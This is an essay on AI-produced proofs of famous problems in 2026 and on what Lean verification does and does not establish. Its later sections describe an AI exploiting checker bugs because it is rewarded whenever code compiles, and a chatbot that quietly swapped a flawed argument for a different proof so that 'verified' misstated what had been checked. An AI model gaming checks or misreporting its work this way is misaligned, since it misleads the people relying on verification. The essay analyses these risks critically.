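*Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees to check Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. After four years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal published the proof in 2005. To remove the remaining doubt, Hales led a project to write a formal proof, which his team finished in 2014.

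Before his colleagues could write the code, Hales reorganised the argument and published it as a book for them to work from. The formal proof therefore came sixteen years after the announcement, and people had a clearer account before the computer checked it. A computer checked the best-known proof of 2026 before people had a clearer account of it.

### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

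∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∆*u* + *f*.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity (internal friction), and *f* is any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side combines the push from pressure, the effect of viscosity in evening out differences in velocity, and the outside force. A second equation keeps the volume of each piece of fluid constant.

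Engineers use these equations to design aircraft and forecast the weather, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth. If its speed could become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up, the equations would stop describing a real fluid at that moment. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof of any of four statements. Under statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Under C and D, some smooth starting flow and smooth outside force lead to a breakdown.

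On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, the outside force stays smooth and the energy stays finite, but the speed grows without limit. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people who talk about "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the versions without an outside force, which this proof does not settle.

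According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents running an unreleased model found the proof in about 88 hours. They sent each other 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Someone who read 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 3,600 years to read them all. A second model then took 17 hours to produce and verify a formal proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the proof cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

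Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working towards the same result. Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admits. OpenAI denies seeing their work, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

### What readers could not find

OpenAI published a 166-page manuscript together with the Lean code. The code compiled, and Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that his colleagues seemed to agree that the proof was correct. Their agreement was based on the code. A team at Cambridge later reported that the code does not match the argument in the manuscript.

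The manuscript was much less useful to them. Gómez-Serrano complained that it does not show which parts are important, which are routine, or how one idea leads to another. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Buckmaster called the paper "terribly written". Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, also found the proof hard to understand. According to the economist Filipe Campante, who cites an interview in *The New York Times*, Tao and his students wished for a human author they could talk to.

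These omissions make a long proof much harder to read. Suppose ten of the 166 pages contain the new ideas and the rest are standard estimates. A specialist who knows which ten can spend four hours on each and skim the others, which takes her about a week. If she doesn't know, she has to give every page the same attention, which takes 664 hours. She may also find a strange condition on page 20 that isn't used until page 120. She can check that the condition holds, but she can't see why anyone would impose it.

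An author can supply much of this in a few paragraphs. Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge had also rushed out their own papers on related equations. He said the papers were not very well written, but that the introduction at least had "all the key ideas".

### The mathematicians respond

On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners published a statement that criticised "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Maynard, who signed it, told NPR that the episode could have shown how well people and AI can work together. OpenAI responded by setting up an independent group of mathematicians to help it review and explain new results. One member, Martin Hairer, had also signed the statement. The group may improve how OpenAI presents its proofs but has no say in how fast the company produces them.

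In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, and on the 26th it announced solutions to three more long-standing problems. One was a 1,147-page proof of the existence half of the Yang–Mills problem in physics. A committee of five physicists accepted the proof in November, although they "do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

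Another was the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns shapes that contain a needle of length one pointing in every direction. Such a shape can have zero area on a flat surface, or zero volume in space. The conjecture is that it must still have the full dimension of the space around it, so in three dimensions it cannot be as thin as a surface. Mathematicians had proved this in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI's proof covers any number of dimensions.

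OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the problem of deciding whether any setting of *n* switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. According to the hypothesis, there is a fixed number *c* above zero such that no method can always answer in fewer than about 2^(*cn*) steps. If the hypothesis is false, then for every *c* above zero, however small, some method beats this limit, although it may be too slow to help with lists of practical length. A programmer who learns only that the hypothesis is false still doesn't know how to write a faster method, and would have to find one in the proof, if it contains one.

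Three days after this announcement, leading mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that many were excited about the progress but criticised the AI companies for keeping details secret and publishing papers that people can hardly read. Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in formal proof at Imperial College London, said the companies were doing only part of the job. OpenAI had released its output on Kakeya and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but experts were only beginning to work out what the results meant.

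### A readable version

Two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, Lei and Ren, had already begun to rewrite the Navier–Stokes proof. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) covered the first half in September, and *Part II* (2026) followed in November. They describe their account as "readable and accessible" and claim no original mathematics. The two parts total more than 280 pages, compared with 166 for the original.

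Their introductions explain how the proof works. It starts with a vortex that shrinks towards a point. When the time left before the blow-up is *λ*², the core is about *λ* wide and slightly longer than that, about *λ*^(1−*δ*), where *δ* is a positive number below 1/200. The speed in the core is about *λ*^(−1−*δ*), so it becomes infinite as *λ* reaches zero. The energy does not. It is proportional to the square of the speed times the volume, and

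*λ*^(−2−2*δ*) × *λ*² × *λ*^(1−*δ*) = *λ*^(1−3*δ*),

which shrinks to zero.

This vortex does not quite satisfy the equations. In a ring-shaped region around its axis, some of the momentum needed to sustain it is missing, and the shortfall grows without limit as the blow-up approaches. An outside force could make up the shortfall only by becoming infinite, which the problem forbids.

The proof makes up the shortfall with small, rapid pulses in the fluid. The pulses add almost nothing to the average velocity, just as a wave such as cos *x* averages zero. But the momentum they carry depends on products of velocities, so it does not average out (the square of cos *x* averages one half). The vortex's motion strengthens each pulse before viscosity damps it, so each pulse stays confined to a small region and lasts only a short time.

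Lei and Ren use two families of pulses. Each pulse carries momentum in its family's direction in proportion to the square of its strength, which is never negative. Similarly, if two people push a cart, one only north and the other only east, they can push it in any direction between north and east, but not south. The vortex must therefore have a shape for which the missing push always lies between the two families' directions. This explains a set of otherwise mysterious inequalities in the first half of the proof, which the pulses in the second half require. Gómez-Serrano could not find this kind of connection in the original.

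The first set of pulses leaves small errors, which may point in any direction. To correct them, the proof changes the strength of existing pulses. If a pulse's strength falls from 10 to 9.9, its push east, which is the square of its strength, falls from 100 to 98.01. This has the same effect as a push west of almost 2, and misses the intended reduction of 2 by only 0.01. Further rounds of correction reduce the remaining error until it shrinks faster than any power of *λ*. The final remainder is smooth even at the moment of the blow-up, and it is the outside force.

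Lei and Ren also change the argument in places. They introduce a simpler model of the vortex's core to explain why the construction works there, and they recalculate the pressure once per round of corrections instead of repeatedly. People can make such changes only if they know what each part of the proof is for. Lei and Ren also trace related uses of small oscillations through earlier human work on fluids. Carter's worry that AI findings may rest on concepts with no human counterpart therefore does not seem to apply to this proof.

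Much of the complaint in September was about how OpenAI's system had written the proof, and Lei and Ren's work is good evidence that people can understand the mathematics. However, only Lei and Ren themselves have judged their version readable, and as specialists they may underestimate what other readers need. The Lean code also does not guarantee that their text is correct, because it checks OpenAI's formal proof and not their rewriting of it.

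Other researchers have also started working with the construction. Within weeks of the announcement, *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) re-examined an exact solution from 1998 in the coordinates that OpenAI's proof uses for its vortex. Such work is better evidence of understanding than a citation, since anyone can use a theorem without following its proof.

### A proof that its author cannot explain

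On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to any given number can differ from a standard estimate. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Lean specialists certified the code the next day.

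Readers of the Navier–Stokes proof had wanted a human author to question. The proof by Alpöge and Claude has one, but he cannot answer every question about it. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (2026), Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude then "far outpaced" him. He warned that his own summary of some parts "might make zero sense".

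Maynard told *The New York Times* that he was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct. He reached that level of certainty within days, although nobody could have read the argument, while Hales's referees were about as confident after four years of reading.

Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he defended Alpöge, comparing him to someone who finds the right book in a library of every possible book and doesn't claim to have written it. Calegari wrote that the work on the Riemann hypothesis could now begin.

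On the same day, another mathematician released Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it, and Masullo said it was incomplete. With the models' help, these readers could follow the draft well enough to find faults in it, whereas no one could follow Alpöge's code, even though it was correct.

Much of the code may be unnecessary. Alpöge himself said it was "full of garbage", and Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team cut it to about 76,000 lines. At one line a minute, a person would need about 140 working years to read the original and less than eight months to read the shorter version. If the report is right, one person could read the whole proof, though understanding it would take longer.

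Alpöge and Buckmaster also released a 79-page paper that day claiming a blow-up with no outside force. If it is correct, it settles the version of the Navier–Stokes problem that most people care about. By late November nobody outside the team had checked it, and the team had not released a numerical calculation that the proof depends on. None of the year's results can win a Clay prize soon, because the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

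### What an unexplained answer is worth

For Maynard, the Navier–Stokes problem "wasn't about only answering this problem, it was about the human understanding behind it". Many mathematicians share this view of their work. Collas (2026) quotes Thurston's 1994 remark that "what we are producing is human understanding". Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, describes the goal of mathematical research similarly on a University of Edinburgh page about a declaration on AI in mathematics.

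However, an answer can be useful even before anyone understands it. For example, OpenAI's result shows that a smooth outside force can make a flow blow up, so an argument that flows always stay smooth must contain a mistake if it would work just as well with such a force. *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) similarly checks proposed conditions for smoothness against the forced blow-up. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof of it would establish their conclusions.

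How much people learn from an unexplained answer depends on what they believed beforehand. Hardly anyone doubted the Riemann hypothesis, so hearing that it is true changed few minds. Maynard said that mathematicians "really wanted to know why it was true". Most experts had also assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true, so they learn a great deal from a disproof even if they can't follow it.

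Machine-checking a proof also helps people know where to look for an explanation. Few specialists would spend months on 166 badly written pages if they thought the argument was probably wrong. Hales's referees spent four years checking whether his proof was correct, whereas Lei and Ren could concentrate on why OpenAI's proof worked. People had learned little from it by September, as Maynard said then, but two months later they had learned much more, partly because they had been confident that there was something to learn.

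### Who will do the explaining

Campante argues that opaque results make human experts more valuable, and he supports this with an experiment on news. He and his colleagues asked some readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones, while a control group saw only real pictures. Those who had seen the AI pictures trusted many news sources less, including the *Süddeutsche*. But they visited its site more often and were more likely to keep their subscriptions.

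Suppose readers can recognise 80% of false stories by themselves and 95% with a good newspaper's help. The newspaper then adds 15 percentage points. If fakes improve so much that the figures fall to 55% and 85%, the newspaper is less reliable but adds 30 points. Campante thinks the same applies to mathematicians who can interpret AI proofs, because their help is worth more when everyone else finds the proofs harder to follow.

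The newspaper comparison fits explaining proofs better than checking them. Readers rely on a newspaper to learn what is true, but Lean can already do most of the checking for a formal proof. Mathematicians are still needed to explain why the result holds. The Navier–Stokes case supports Campante on this point, since the manuscript became much more useful after two specialists rewrote it.

There may not be enough specialists to do this for every result. If 300 further proofs each took two people two months, the work would take 100 person-years. AI systems could do some of it. Lei and Ren used AI tools to draft and polish their text, and the arguments in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) were developed and checked with help from OpenAI's own model. If such systems learn to explain their proofs well, human interpreters may lose much of the advantage that Campante describes.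 Readers would then have to judge whether a clear explanation is also accurate.

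## What a machine-checked proof does and does not establish

Mathematicians accepted several of the AI-written proofs of 2026 because a computer had checked them in Lean, not because anyone had followed the arguments. A reader who relies on Lean still has to check that the formal statement means what the sender claimed, that the code compiles without gaps or added assumptions, and that the checking program is sound. This is usually far less work than checking the argument itself, but it can require an expert.

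### How Lean checks a proof

Suppose a user wants to prove that the square of every even number is even. She writes the statement in Lean, where "*a* is even" means that *a* is twice some number *c*. She must then supply a number that is half of *a*². If she offers 2*c*², Lean checks that 2*c* × 2*c* = 2 × 2*c*², which follows from the rules of multiplication. If she offers *c*², Lean rejects the proof because 4*c*² does not generally equal 2*c*².

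People rarely write out every small step of a formal proof. They use programs that search for the steps, or an AI system that writes the whole proof. These tools don't have to be reliable, because a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof against a fixed set of logical rules. A formal proof is therefore a certificate that the kernel verifies.

A proof that compiles can still depend on something that nobody has proved. If a user types "sorry" in place of a proof, Lean gives a warning but treats the statement as proved. A user can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean takes as true without proof. Someone who added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could "prove" it in one line. Both are easy to detect, because a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any use of "sorry". An ordinary theorem depends on at most three axioms, all standard.

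The kernel may contain a bug that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. Kevin Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) discusses this possibility and links to an account of one such bug from August 2026. A mathematician is very unlikely to trigger such a bug through an honest mistake. An AI system that is rewarded whenever its code compiles is more likely to find one, because it may try a huge number of variations. A second, independently written kernel would probably not have the same bug, so running both gives good protection.

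Checking a formal proof can also take more computing power than a laptop has, and readers without a powerful enough machine have to rely on the word of someone who has one. Anthropic used AI to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code and asked Buzzard to look at it. He opened it in an isolated part of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files, and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and he compiled it there.

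### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Before compiling anything, Buzzard would ask whether the formal statement matches the informal one. His example is a two-line definition in Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In ordinary notation, it reads:

For all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ.

A Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be any natural numbers is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The actual theorem requires all three to be positive. The faulty definition still compiles, since Lean checks only that it is a meaningful statement, but a proof of it could not compile.

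A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it false, because it can go unnoticed, while a false statement tends to come to light when nobody can prove it. Suppose the author remembers to make the numbers positive but writes "if *n* is a multiple of 4" in place of "if *n* ≥ 3". That statement is true and follows from a short argument that Fermat found, so Lean would accept the proof. A reader who saw only the theorem's name and a report that the code had compiled might think the author had proved all of Fermat's Last Theorem.

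Any mathematician who knows Lean would spot the missing condition in Buzzard's example. Other statements are much harder to read. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains definitions and theorems that human experts have checked, but it doesn't yet have everything mathematicians need. One attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib and includes no proof of the conjecture.

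Buzzard also discusses the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. It consists of some infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. To know what Axiom's theorem states, a reader has to understand about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, which would take about 93 hours at one line a minute. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

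He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. But if a definition were so loose that every simple group satisfied it, the theorem would be trivially true, and the proof would not reveal the mistake.

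### Papers whose code proves something else

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, and Buzzard reports that around 45% came with some Lean code. He counts 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them (13%), the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Buzzard suspects that the company published before finishing some of the formal proofs.

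One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers this impressive in itself, but someone who heard that "the paper comes with Lean code" could easily believe that a computer had confirmed the full conjecture.

OpenAI has since retracted three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, but this is weak evidence of the code's value, because about 55% of all the manuscripts had no Lean code. A single error behind all three retractions was therefore slightly more likely than not to fall among those papers by chance. Even three unrelated errors would all have fallen among them about 17% of the time (0.55³).

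A better reason to trust a paper with code is that its main theorem is true if the code states the theorem correctly and passes the other checks. For many of the manuscripts, nobody had done these checks systematically by mid-November, though Buzzard has no reason to think any would fail.

### A wrong proof that came out right

Even when the formal statement is exactly right, the formal proof may not be the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, studied what happens when an AI system turns a written proof into Lean code, a process called autoformalisation. They begin with a simple theorem:

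Let *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1. Then *p*(*x*) ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1.

A chatbot was given this incorrect proof: *p* has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is at least zero because neither factor is negative when *x* ≥ −1.

Setting *x* = 0 exposes both mistakes. The factorisation is wrong, because *p*(0) is 1 but (0 − 1)(0 + 1)² is −1, and the factor *x* − 1 is negative. The correct factorisation squares *x* − 1 instead of *x* + 1, giving *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The square is never negative, and *x* + 1 is not negative when *x* ≥ −1, so the theorem is true.

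Bastounis and colleagues asked the chatbot to write the incorrect argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned code with the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted the code. Someone who knew only that Lean had "verified the proof" would have believed the written argument was sound.

A correct argument can change in the same way. In another of their examples, the theorem is that a quantity calculated from a symmetric table of numbers is never negative. For a table with the rows *a*, *b* and *b*, *c*, the quantity is *a*² + 2*b*² + *c*². The written proof changes coordinates so that only the diagonal entries remain, then adds their squares. The chatbot's code skipped the change of coordinates and added the squares of all the original entries. Both proofs are correct, but Lean checked only the chatbot's.

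This happens because an autoformaliser typically proposes a proof in Lean, runs the code, and revises the proof until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process rewards it for keeping to the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different proof.

### Four derivatives or five

Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One example comes from Lemma 8.6, which concerns a function *F* that repeats in two directions, like a pattern of tiles. The lemma uses a second function, *N*⁻¹*F*, whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is *F*. Write ‖*F*‖ᵣ for the largest size of *F* and all its derivatives up to order *r*. The two versions of the estimate are:

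- Paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄
- Code: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*ₘ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

Here *C*ₘ and *K*ₘ are constants that do not depend on *F*. To control *m* derivatives of the result, the paper's estimate requires *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, and the code's requires *m* + 5. The code's estimate is therefore weaker and does not prove the paper's.

The difference comes from how each version adds up waves. Any function of this kind is a sum of waves, each with whole-number frequencies *k*₁ and *k*₂ in the two directions. To get *N*⁻¹*F*, we divide the strength of each wave by a multiple of (√2 − 1)*k*₁ + *k*₂. This expression is never zero for the waves that occur, because √2 is irrational, but it can be small. For *k*₁ = 12 and *k*₂ = −5 it is about −0.03, because 17/12 is close to √2. Dividing by it makes the wave about 34 times stronger.

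At frequency *r*, this division can strengthen a wave by at most a factor proportional to *r*. Taking *m* derivatives of the result adds a factor of *r*ᵐ. A bound on *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* means its waves weaken at least as fast as 1/*r*ᵐ⁺⁴. Multiplying these three factors gives 1/*r*³. There are roughly *r* waves at each frequency, so together they contribute about 1/*r*², which has a finite sum over all frequencies. The code does a similar calculation with 1/*r*⁴ in place of 1/*r*³, which requires one more derivative than necessary.

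This mismatch does not affect the theorem, because the Lean code proves it using the weaker estimate. It also does not show that the paper's stronger estimate is wrong, but anyone who uses that estimate elsewhere cannot cite the code in support.

In a second example, the paper and the code differ in both the estimate and its proof. The paper bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region, as a step towards proving that two solutions are the same. Its proof relies on a theorem from an earlier publication. The code avoids that theorem and proves a bound with an extra quantity, and the two bounds are hard to compare.

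Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They argue only that the Lean code does not show that it is, and that the written proof needs the same scrutiny as any other paper. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Lei and Ren's rewriting is separate evidence for the written proof, since they worked through the argument itself.

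### How much the undecidability result implies

Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They imagine a textbook with a long list of polynomials. For one of them, *p*, the textbook's author defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

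This is less trivial than it looks, because *n* may not exist. For example, if *p* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, then every *n* has a solution, namely *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0, so there is no smallest *n* without one, and *r* is undefined. But Lean's usual operation for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A careless translation therefore gives *n* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean confirms a statement about a number that the textbook never defined.

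To avoid this, a translator would have to know whether *n* exists. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Deciding whether *n* exists is even harder. With a hypothetical device that could tell whether any program stops, someone could check for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on whether a search for solutions would ever succeed. They would eventually find *n* if it existed, but if it did not, the testing would go on for ever. Bastounis and colleagues show that other ambiguities are harder still, with no upper limit on how hard they can be.

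The theorem rules out a translator that gets every possible case right, which no human translator can do either. It doesn't show that many texts cause such failures. Similarly, mathematicians prove theorems every day even though no program can decide the truth of every mathematical statement. A translator can also refuse to translate a text or ask its author for more information.

In this example, the gap is also in the textbook, because its author never showed that *n* exists. Lean has another way to define a smallest number, which requires a proof that such a number exists. A translator that used it would have no proof to supply, so the code would not compile. The failure would correctly point to the gap without requiring the translator to solve the problem.

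The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes code are unrelated to undecidability. Bastounis and colleagues show examples in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified each mismatch in just over three minutes. They had told the model which estimate to examine and that they were concerned about it, which made the task much easier than searching the whole proof for mismatches. Still, the results suggest that many translation errors are ordinary ones that a careful reader or another system can find.

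Their best practical evidence comes from Meta. In spring 2026 the company announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines. Other AI systems had done most of the checking that the translations were faithful to the books. Members of the Lean community quickly disputed the announcement. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy looked through them and could not find one without a fatal error. In the folder on algebraic geometry, Brian Nugent found that the successful parts seemed to be exactly those already in Mathlib. These were comments in a discussion, not a systematic audit, but they show that a large body of code can compile even when much of it does not match the source.

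### The Yang–Mills proof

The central question about OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof was whether the right theorem had been formalised. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe every fundamental force except gravity. Their predictions come from well-tested approximations and simulations, according to 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on a physicist's blog. Nobody had proved that the exact theory rests on axioms that make sense, which is what mathematicians mean when they ask whether it exists.

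Mathematicians commonly replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, on which the theory is easy to define. They then make the grid finer and the region larger, and try to show that the results approach a limit that satisfies the axioms. In an earlier report on the Millennium Prize problem, the physicist Michael Douglas equated its "existence" half with proving that the theory satisfies a standard set of axioms. The other half, the mass gap, roughly means that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero.

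OpenAI's models finished a written proof of existence on 9 September and a formal one on 16 October, according to an announcement that Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). OpenAI then gave the material to a committee of five physicists, which included Douglas and was chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. The committee kept the material private while it worked, although the mathematicians who advise OpenAI called for immediate release.

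The committee could not realistically have checked the 1,147-page text line by line, and it concentrated on the Lean code. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a statement of 3 November, that they were comparing the code's definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the code agreed with the informal account. A week later they said they were satisfied and released the code, which is around a million lines long, according to Mint.

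Douglas and colleagues wrote in another statement on 25 November that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". They found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as a test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

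A theorem of this kind can be too weak. In an extreme case, Lean would accept a proof that "some theory satisfies the axioms" even if the proof only constructed a theory of particles that never affect each other. Such a theory satisfies the usual axioms, and mathematicians have known how to construct one for decades, but it is not Yang–Mills theory. OpenAI's test was evidently much closer to what it had announced, but only people who knew what Yang–Mills theory is supposed to be could notice that something was missing.

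The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, an omission that Lean cannot detect. The proof builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s.

On the same day, the committee released all the remaining material, including the long text. It marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it knew about. It still thought checking before release had been worthwhile, but said the physics community, not the group that applies the rules, should set them for such delays.

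### Is it the result the prize asks for?

In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), Woit does not accept that OpenAI has solved half of the prize problem. He cites the official problem description, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, where, as Woit quotes it, Jaffe and Witten "specifically exclude weak-existence (compactness)" unless the solver uses some other method to prove more about the limit, such as the mass gap or the axioms. Woit argues that OpenAI proved this weak kind of existence, without the mass gap or anything comparable.

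A compactness argument proves that some sequence of better and better approximations to a theory has a limit, but it may reveal very little about that limit, and another sequence might have a different one. Similarly, any endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains some selection that approaches a limit. The list 0.1, 0.9, 0.01, 0.99, 0.001, 0.999 and so on does not approach any single value, but every second number approaches 1 and the rest approach 0. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that it proves neither a unique limit for infinite volume nor the mass gap.

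In its statement of 25 November, the committee did not reply to Woit. One of its members, Arthur Jaffe, wrote the official description with Edward Witten. Witten told The Economist, in an article carried by Mint, that the proof was a "very important milestone", and guessed that a proof of the mass gap was "pretty far off". Jaffe's membership and Witten's comments suggest that the two people who know the clause best take the result seriously, but neither has publicly explained how it fits the clause.

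On a strict reading, a proof by compactness needs both the mass gap and the axioms, because the clause mentions them together. Woit's objection to the words "part of the Millennium Prize problem" is therefore serious, though it does not affect whether the formal theorem is true. A defender could argue that the clause allows compactness if the solver proves other properties of the limit, and that satisfying the axioms is such a property, which would fit Douglas's earlier division of the problem. No prize money depends on which reading is right, since the prize requires both existence and the mass gap.

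Lean cannot resolve this disagreement, because Woit and the committee could agree about every line of the code and still disagree about whether it proves what the announcement led people to expect. The 4 gravitons blogger had thought of the existence of Yang–Mills theory as partly a social problem, since a solution might convince one person and seem totally unsatisfactory to another. After OpenAI's announcement he suspected he had been wrong, but the dispute with Woit fits the blogger's original view quite well.

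Woit has a stronger case against another part of the announcement, OpenAI's claim to have constructed a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory that covers all known particles. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), written after the material became public, he objects that the construction has no Higgs field, which gives many of those particles their mass. The committee had not finished assessing this part, and Woit called its first assessments "highly incomplete". If he is right about the missing field, OpenAI's description is misleading even if a computer has checked all the mathematics.

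Even Woit wrote, in a reply to a reader, that an AI-written mathematics paper must contain something worthwhile if it has a Lean-verified proof of a new and important result. He sees no such assurance for AI-written papers in theoretical physics.

### Checking the statement

Besides reading a formal statement for mistakes, people can test its definitions on cases where they know the answer. Suppose an AI-written library defines a prime as a number with no divisors except 1 and itself. The definition looks right, but it makes 1 a prime. A reader who tries to prove in Lean that 2 is prime, that 4 is not and that 1 is not will fail on the last. The committee's stronger tests had a similar purpose. Such tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to look for.

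Two experts can also write the same statement separately and use Lean to prove that their versions are equivalent. If the proof succeeds, any remaining mistake must be one that both experts made. This works better when they do not start from the same AI-written draft.

How hard it is to check a formal statement depends more on the theorem than on the length of its proof. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state using definitions that were already in Mathlib, so specialists could quickly confirm what Alpöge's 17 million lines of code were supposed to prove. The Yang–Mills code was much shorter, but five physicists needed about two weeks and had to write new tests to check its statement to their satisfaction.

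AI systems can help with this work, as GPT-6 Astra did with the Navier–Stokes estimates. They can compare definitions, suggest test cases and translate code back into ordinary language. But an announcement is written for people, so someone who understands the subject has to decide whether the formal theorem matches what readers would take the announcement to mean. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a mathematician who knows Lean can check this in a minute. A reader who knows neither Lean nor quantum physics cannot check it for Yang–Mills and has to decide which experts to believe.

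## When it is reasonable to rely on an output one cannot check

Most of what anyone knows comes from what other people tell them, which philosophers call testimony. A reader who has to decide which experts to believe about the Yang–Mills proof is in a common position, and philosophers have asked when it is reasonable to believe testimony.

### Believing without the evidence

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could look into any one of these beliefs, but he would not have time to look into them all. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational, because a layperson who has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for a claim also has good reasons to believe the claim, even if she could never follow the expert's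 reasoning.

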